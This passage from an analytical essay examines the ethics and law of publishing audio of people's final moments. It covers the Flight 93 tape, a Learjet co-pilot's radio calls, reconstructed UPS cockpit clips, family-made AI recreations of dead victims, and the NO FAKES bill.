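It isn't clear whether any relative asked her to release the audio to everyone. Her approach gave each of them a veto, so she didn't need to find out how many felt differently. The tape still mattered to people who wanted the crew remembered. Sandy Dahl, the captain's widow, had been unable to talk about his last moments because of the case. The day after the tape was played, she was able to describe them without anyone broadcasting his voice. In ABC News' *Flight 93 Pilot's Wife Recalls Terror of Recording* (2006), she said that her husband had stayed in the cockpit, injured but alive,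 for quite a long time while the hijacker was at the controls.

The objectors accepted that strangers would hear the recording once, in a courtroom, where a jury had a decision to make. But anyone can replay a file posted on X, cut it, add music and send it to a victim's relative. These objections would apply to the UPS clips even if the sound were poor, since the Flight 93 families had described the voices they heard as muffled.

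Brinkema controlled the tape, so she could ask the families before deciding. Nobody controlled the UPS audio once the NTSB had published the spectrogram. The people who made the clips could still have written to the families and waited for an answer, although no law required them to. The private session in 2002 is a precedent for letting the UPS pilots' relatives hear the real recording, if they want to, without releasing it to the public.

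### The Learjet co-pilot's last calls

On 1 November 2026, a Learjet 60 flying from Texas to the Bahamas crashed in Palm Beach County, Florida, killing all nine people aboard. The co-pilot, Nathalia Gadelha Filgueiras, was 20. In audio of the flight's last moments, she reports icing and turbulence, declares an emergency, and gives the plane's rate of descent as it falls. A longtime friend told CBS News that the audio was "definitely, probably the worst thing I've ever heard" (*Friend of co-pilot in Florida plane crash says audio of last moments*, 2026).

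The audio was radio traffic. CBS described it as air traffic control audio, and Kharade (2026), in *Who Was Nathalia Gadelha Filgueiras?*, credited LiveATC.net, a website that streams and archives pilots' conversations with controllers. Several outlets made it sound like a leaked cockpit recording. For example, Gibbs and McFall (2026), in *Who was Nathalia Gadelha Filgueiras?*, called it "chilling audio from the cockpit".

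The dates show that the audio did not come from the cockpit voice recorder. The audio was in the news on the day of the crash, but the NTSB did not announce that it had found the recorder until 9 November, according to Aero Crew News' *NTSB Recovers Cockpit Voice Recorder from Fatal Florida Learjet Crash* (2026). By then the agency had already sent the recorder to its laboratory in Washington.

People can publish this kind of audio because it was sent by radio, on frequencies that anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up. US wiretap law allows people to receive aeronautical radio. The Communications Act generally restricts repeating other people's radio messages, but it makes an exception for messages about aircraft in distress. The ban on releasing cockpit recordings doesn't apply, since it binds the NTSB and LiveATC's recording didn't come from the NTSB.

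If the Learjet's cockpit recorder was working, it should contain the same emergency calls, probably more clearly. It is slightly absurd that the NTSB is not allowed to release that version when millions of people could already listen to the other one.

The difference makes some sense, because a pilot speaking on the radio presses a switch, knowing that a controller and other crews will hear. Filgueiras was the pilot assigned to talk to air traffic control, and she was asking for outside attention. The cockpit recorder captured what she said to the captain, Jeff Gregory, when the switch was off, but that recording isn't public. The UPS clip came from a cockpit recorder, so it could include remarks that the pilots meant only for each other.

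Radio traffic also records government work, because the controller is usually a federal employee. Listeners to the Learjet calls can judge how the controller handled the emergency, which comes much closer to meeting Johnson's test than the Challenger crew's tone of voice did.

However, neither reason makes the audio easier for a friend to hear. Someone defending the UPS clips could fairly point out that, if the law were meant only to spare the bereaved, it would make little sense to withhold a cockpit recording but let everyone play a mayday call. But the law allows the mayday call partly because radio is open by design, and allowing one painful recording is little reason to create another from a picture that the NTSB published by mistake.

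### A father who listened many times

Allan Filgueiras, the co-pilot's father and a pilot himself, reacted differently from her friend. *Dad of 20-year-old co-pilot in Florida Learjet crash* (Funk, 2026) reported that he had played the calls "many times", looking for a clue to the crash, and thought how tough she was. He told ABC News that listening was "extremely painful" but that he also heard her courage (*Pilot father of 20-year-old co-pilot in Learjet crash*, 2026).

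He had a practical reason to talk about it. People online were saying she had been too inexperienced for the job, although she had flown more than 1,300 hours. His lawyer said the family held the news conference to protect her reputation as well as her memory.

This is the closest any relative in these cases comes to supporting a last recording, which makes it harder to assume that every pilot's family would want silence. But it isn't consent, because the calls were public before he could have had any say, and he used them as best he could.

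Listeners also disagreed about what they heard. Funk described Filgueiras calmly reporting ice. A Daily Mail story by Baum (2026), *Distressing final cockpit audio as female pilot screams in terror*, which a user copied to the forum Free Republic, said her tone descended into panic and her voice broke. The two accounts partly describe different moments, but Baum's headline is what NASA had warned the court about 35 years earlier. A reporter listening to a reconstruction might also mistake roughness introduced by the method for fear.

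According to the same copy, the Daily Mail decided not to publish the final seconds of audio because they were extremely distressing, but it printed her last words. NASA and Brinkema had also made the transcript public but not the audio, though no court or statute required the newspaper to do this. The people who posted the UPS clips could also have shared only the words, which the NTSB had already published.

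## AI voices of the dead made with and without the family's consent

Allan Filgueiras listened to a recording that already existed. Other bereaved relatives have used AI to generate new speech in a dead person's voice, rather than to reconstruct a real recording. Reactions to these voices suggest that neither the technology nor the failure to ask the families fully explains why people dislike the UPS clips. If the technology were the whole reason, people would dislike these voices at least as much, and if the lack of consent were, hardly anyone would be troubled by a voice that the family made itself.

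### Six voices calling Congress

On 14 February 2024, six years after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, two gun-control groups launched a website called the Shotline. Manuel and Patricia Oliver, whose son Joaquin died at Parkland, had started one of the groups, Change the Ref. The website held six AI-generated messages in voices resembling those of people shot dead in different incidents over the previous decade. Visitors could send the messages to congressional offices, according to Michigan Public's *Gun violence killed them. Now, their voices will lobby Congress* (2024).

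The other group, March For Our Lives, said in its press release that the victims' families had provided the audio used to build the voices. Manuel Oliver told CNN (2024) that some bereaved parents had been reluctant to take part. Reluctant parents could decline to provide recordings, a choice the UPS pilots' relatives never had.

The AI recreation of Joaquin's voice said that Congress had done nothing for six years. In the text that Democracy Now! broadcast, it also described his death in the first person: "My body was destroyed by a weapon of war." The voice told listeners that his parents had used AI to recreate it. Including this disclosure in the speech was sensible, because a caption can disappear when somebody copies a file.

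Earlier that month, the Federal Communications Commission had announced that robocall scams using AI-generated voices broke telecommunications law. KSL's *These 6 young people died by gun violence*, a CNN report, quoted an expert who thought the parents were probably not breaking the commission's rules, because they were open about using AI and weren't trying to defraud anyone. The expert also assumed the parents had the families' permission.

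Oliver said he understood why the voices made some people uncomfortable, but that anyone more comfortable with children being shot than with the voices had something wrong with them. This is a good answer to squeamishness, but it doesn't address the problem of speaking for Joaquin, who was 17 when he died and can't have had a view on what Congress did in the following six years. March For Our Lives wrote that the victims would tell their stories "in their own voices", which is an overstatement because the voices were imitations reading a script.

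### A sister's script in an Arizona court

Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, died in a road-rage shooting in Arizona in November 2021. In 2025 his family played a video at the sentencing of Gabriel Horcasitas, who had been convicted of manslaughter for shooting Pelkey. In it, an AI likeness of Pelkey addressed the court and, at times, Horcasitas. "In another life, we probably could have been friends," it told him, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

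Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script, and she made the video with her husband and a friend. She had spent two years listing things to say at the hearing but got stuck when she sat down to write, according to Michigan Public's *Family shows AI video of slain victim as an impact statement* (2025). CBS News reported that she was able to write once she thought about what her brother would have said, because she knew he would have forgiven the shooter.

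Judge Lang responded, "I love that AI." He said the statement felt genuine and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" reflected the character he had heard about that day, as ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reported. Horcasitas's sentence was a year longer than prosecutors had sought, but that doesn't show whether the video made any difference.

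The judge's reaction shows that labelling a video as AI does not always stop viewers from treating its words as the dead person's own. He knew the video was AI, since he thanked the family for it, yet he spoke of the forgiveness as Pelkey's. If Wales had said that her brother would have forgiven the shooter, everyone would have taken it as her opinion. The video presented the same opinion in the first person, with Pelkey's face and an imitation of his voice.

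In this case the opinion was probably good. Family and friends had submitted dozens of statements, according to KSL's *He was killed in a road-rage shooting*, an Associated Press report. The New York Times reported that they came from people including soldiers who had served with Pelkey, fellow missionaries and a prom date. The judge could compare the script with these statements.

Wales defended the video by comparing AI to a hammer, which can be used to break a window or build a house. The comparison is fair, but a court would still need some way to tell whether a family was using AI destructively or constructively. A relative with a grudge could write a vengeful script, and the dead man would appear just as sincere in the video.

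### Joaquin Oliver's interview

On 4 August 2025, which would have been Joaquin Oliver's 25th birthday, the former CNN correspondent Jim Acosta interviewed an AI avatar of him. The five-minute interview covered basketball, Star Wars and gun violence. According to Semafor, his parents had made the avatar from things he had written, said and posted online. Acosta openly presented it as an avatar, and Joaquin's father, Manuel Oliver, told Acosta he wasn't trying to bring his son back to life but enjoyed hearing his voice again.

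The reaction to Jim Acosta's interview was much harsher than the one in the Arizona courtroom. TheWrap's *Jim Acosta’s Interview With AI Parkland Shooting Victim Torched* quoted a Bluesky user who accused Acosta of "facilitating a grotesque puppet show" at the expense of grieving parents. The Spectator Australia's *Jim Acosta’s AI interview is a Black Mirror monster* (2025) called the interview ghoulish.

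Mediaite's *Dad Hits Back At Critics Slamming Jim Acosta Talk With AI Model* reported Acosta's reply that the father had approached him. That mostly answers the charge that Acosta was using the parents. Oliver replied that the real problem was the shooting of his son. He was right that the shooting mattered far more, but people can be appalled by it and still think the avatar was unfair to Joaquin.

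The critics had a better case here than they would have had against the Shotline. The Olivers could check a recorded message before anyone sent it, but presumably could not approve each answer in a conversation. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) warns that because AI generates new answers, such a bot will inevitably say things the real person never said. When Acosta's conversation turned to guns, the avatar recommended a mix of stronger laws, mental health support and "community engagement", which sounds more like a political campaign's language than a teenager's.

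### Zelda Williams and the videos of her father

In October 2025 the film director Zelda Williams asked people on Instagram to stop sending her AI videos of her father, the comedian Robin Williams. TheWrap's *Robin Williams’ Daughter Begs Fans to Stop Sending Her AI Videos* quotes her post: "Stop believing I wanna see it or that I'll understand." PetaPixel's *Robin Williams’ Daughter Condemns Sora 2 AI Videos of Her Late Father* (2025) linked the videos to OpenAI's video generator Sora 2.

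Zelda Williams told people to stop sending her AI videos of her father and to stop assuming she would want to see them, which suggests that some senders may have meant them kindly. She knew the videos were AI, so a clearer label wouldn't have helped. She said they were not what her father would want and called the practice "puppeteering" (Smith, 2025, *Zelda Williams says ‘stop sending me AI videos of Dad’*). The London law firm Mishcon de Reya used her case to illustrate how harrowing such recreations can be for relatives who had no part in making them.

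She asked people to stop doing this "to everyone even, full stop", which suggests that she dislikes the practice in general and not only the lack of permission. The part of her complaint that applies most directly to the UPS clips is that strangers decided what a daughter would see of her dead father. Her father was famous, and hours of his real performances are on sale. The UPS pilots were not public performers, so most people who heard the clips have probably never heard the pilots' voices except in an approximation of their last half-minute.

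### Four different objections

People who call a recreated voice wrong may object for any of four reasons: the person who died never agreed to it, the relatives never agreed to it, the person never said the words, or the audience hears someone in the last moments of life. The table shows which reasons apply to each case.

| Objection | UPS clips | Shotline | Pelkey video | Oliver interview | Williams videos |
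|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consent from the dead | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes, according to his daughter |
| No consent from relatives | Yes, as far as is known | No | No | No | Yes |
| Words the person never said | No, on present evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Presumably |
| Exposure of the moment of death | Yes | Described but not heard | No | No | No |

The first objection, that the pilots never consented, probably applies to Joaquin Oliver and Pelkey too, since they died in 2018 and 2021, before ordinary families could easily make AI recreations. Anyone who condemns the UPS clips only for that reason should also condemn the Olivers and Wales, and some people would. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* cites a milder position from two researchers, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, who hold that permission is best given by the person while alive, but that the next of kin's permission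 is the minimum.

By that standard, the Shotline, the Pelkey video and the Oliver interview pass, while the UPS clips and the Williams videos fail. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska also propose "mutual consent", which requires that the dead person agreed to supply the data and that the survivor agrees to engage with the result. The families' own projects probably fail this stricter test too, because the dead had not agreed. The survivor's agreement matters most when a recreation reaches someone uninvited. Zelda Williams hadn't agreed when people sent her the videos, and neither would a pilot's widow who came across a clip on X. The staff who answered the Shotline's calls hadn't agreed either, though congressional staff normally take unwelcome calls about gun policy as part of their job.

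The third objection explains why the Olivers were criticized even though they had consented. Parents can permit the use of their son's voice, but their permission doesn't make the avatar's opinions his. As far as anyone knows, this objection doesn't apply to the UPS clips, so defenders can fairly say that the clips are more truthful than the Pelkey video.

That defence is open to the fourth objection, because the clips are truthful about the last half-minute of three men's lives. None of the synthetic voices reproduces sound from a person's last moments. Even the Shotline message, which describes Joaquin's death bluntly, contains no sound from the school. A family can think of an imitation as an imitation, but the sound in the UPS clips derives from the pilots' actual voices just before they died.

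The cases suggest that the main objection to the UPS clips is that they expose the pilots' last moments without the families' agreement, rather than that they were made with AI. A relative would have had the same complaint if someone had written the code by hand. In other settings, AI recreations may help the bereaved. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) proposes using an avatar in the empty chair exercise, in which a grieving person talks to someone who has died. That use is private, and the bereaved person chooses it.

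Consent would also be harder to get for a cockpit recording than for a synthetic voice. The Olivers could agree to a recreation of Joaquin without affecting anyone else's child. The UPS recording contains three men talking to one another, so releasing it with only one family's permission would expose the other two families. A fair release would need all three families to agree.

### What research says about attitudes

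The reactions of these few vocal people don't show what most people think. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), a press release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, includes a statement from the Recording Industry Association of America that polling had found 92 percent of Americans were concerned about the impact of AI deepfakes. The association was campaigning for the bill and gave no sample size. Concern about deepfakes in general is also weak evidence of what people think about a family recreating a son's voice or a stranger reconstructing a pilot's.

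*Remember You* (2026) is an interview study of people who use "deadbots", chatbots that imitate someone who has died. The participants had chosen to use a deadbot, so their experiences can't be generalised to relatives who find a recreation they never asked for. The researchers got each participant's consent first and let them skip questions or stop at any time. If someone showed distress, they paused the interview and switched to simpler questions. They thought that even talking about a dead relative called for a warning and a chance to opt out, which people don't get when they come across a recreated voice while scrolling through X.

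A useful experiment would separately vary three things about the audio described to participants: whether the voice is synthetic or reconstructed, whether the family agreed, and whether it presents an ordinary conversation or the person's last moments. If consent is what matters, it should change people's answers by about the same amount for both technologies.

### State publicity rights

Some US states recognise a post-mortem right of publicity, which lets heirs control the use of a dead person's name, likeness or voice. Many of these laws grew out of disputes over who could make money from a celebrity, and they often apply only if the person's identity had commercial value and the use is commercial.

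An unpaid post of a cargo pilot's voice would probably meet neither condition. A claim in Kentucky, where the crash happened, or in California or New York could therefore succeed only if that state's law doesn't impose these conditions or relaxes them for digital replicas. The families would also have to establish which state's law applied, since the person who posted a clip could live anywhere. Even a law that covered private people and unpaid uses might cover only invented performances, which is the problem with the main federal proposal.

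### The NO FAKES bill

Senators introduced the NO FAKES Act of 2026 on 20 May, the same day Manley posted about the spectrogram. The bill would give everyone a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. Its backers include record companies, film studios, the actors' union, YouTube and OpenAI.

The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the NO FAKES Act on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The voice vote was unanimous, Donaldson (2026) wrote in an alert for the law firm Holland & Knight. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September. BillTrack50's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the House version was introduced and sent to committee on 20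 May, and lists no later step. As of early December, the bill is not known to have become law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

On paper, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as reported by the committee, avoids both of the usual obstacles in state law. It covers any human being "living or dead", whether or not the person ever made money from their voice, and someone who posts a replica for free can be liable. The right passes to the heirs, who could sue an individual for $5,000 per work or for their actual losses plus the poster's profits, whichever is greater. Labelling the replica as AI-made is not a defence.

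But the UPS clips may not be digital replicas at all. Under the bill, a replica must be newly created, "highly realistic" and readily identifiable as a particular person. It must also meet one of two further tests:

- the person did not actually perform or appear in the recording, or
- the person did, but somebody has materially altered the "fundamental character" of the performance or appearance.

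The pilots did say the words in the cockpit. A lawyer for the families could argue that the clip is a new recording in which the pilots never appeared, since a computer generated its waveform from a picture. That argument is weak, because the clip is meant to reproduce what they said. The second test is just as hard to meet, because a faithful reconstruction hasn't changed the character of what happened, and one distorted enough to change it may no longer be highly realistic.

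Rather perversely, the families could probably sue under the bill if someone cloned the pilots' voices from old training videos and invented a cockpit argument, but probably not if someone recovered their real last words. The bill was written to address impersonation, and the UPS clips are closer to a leak.

Even if a court treated the clips as replicas, the bill wouldn't cover the original posts of May 2026, because it applies only to conduct after enactment. It would protect people who died before enactment, including the pilots, so a new upload after that date could be a violation. McElhone wouldn't be liable for his reconstruction, which he kept to himself, because the bill doesn't penalise making a replica privately. Donaldson's summary refers to people who "produce or distribute" a replica, but the bill's text penalises making a replica available to the public, or distributing a tool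 designed to make unauthorised replicas of a particular person.

The most useful part of the bill for a family might be its removal procedure. The heirs could notify a platform such as X or Reddit. To be protected from liability, the platform would then have to take down the replica and remove later uploads that matched its digital fingerprint. The NTSB had no comparable power in May. But the fingerprints would work poorly against reconstructions because the Griffin-Lim algorithm starts from random phases. Anyone who still had the image could run the algorithm again and get a slightly different file that might not match.

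The bill also treats a voice as property, which suits grieving families poorly. The right would belong to whoever inherited or bought it, and that might not be the relative who is upset. Pelkey's sister, for example, might have needed another heir's written permission to show her video. The right would last ten years after death, and the owner could renew it only by showing recent, authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness. The continued sale of Robin Williams's films would count. A pilot's family that wanted nobody to hear his voice would have no public use to show, and would lose the right in November 2035.

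The bill's exceptions for news, commentary, satire and some documentaries would protect much reporting about the clips, including a broadcast that played one because it was the subject of the story. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, a post for the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, still called the bill another layer of internet censorship that fails to target the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The UPS clips support her point about privacy, because they are a clear case of harm that a bill with rules on licensing, renewals and record contracts would probably not cover.

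A narrower law could let close relatives demand the removal of audio that reproduces or reconstructs a non-public recording of someone's death. It would need an exception for reporting on official wrongdoing, and courts might still find that it restricted too much speech. The NO FAKES bill would override many new state laws on digital replicas, but if a reconstruction isn't a replica under the bill's definition, Kentucky could still pass such a law.
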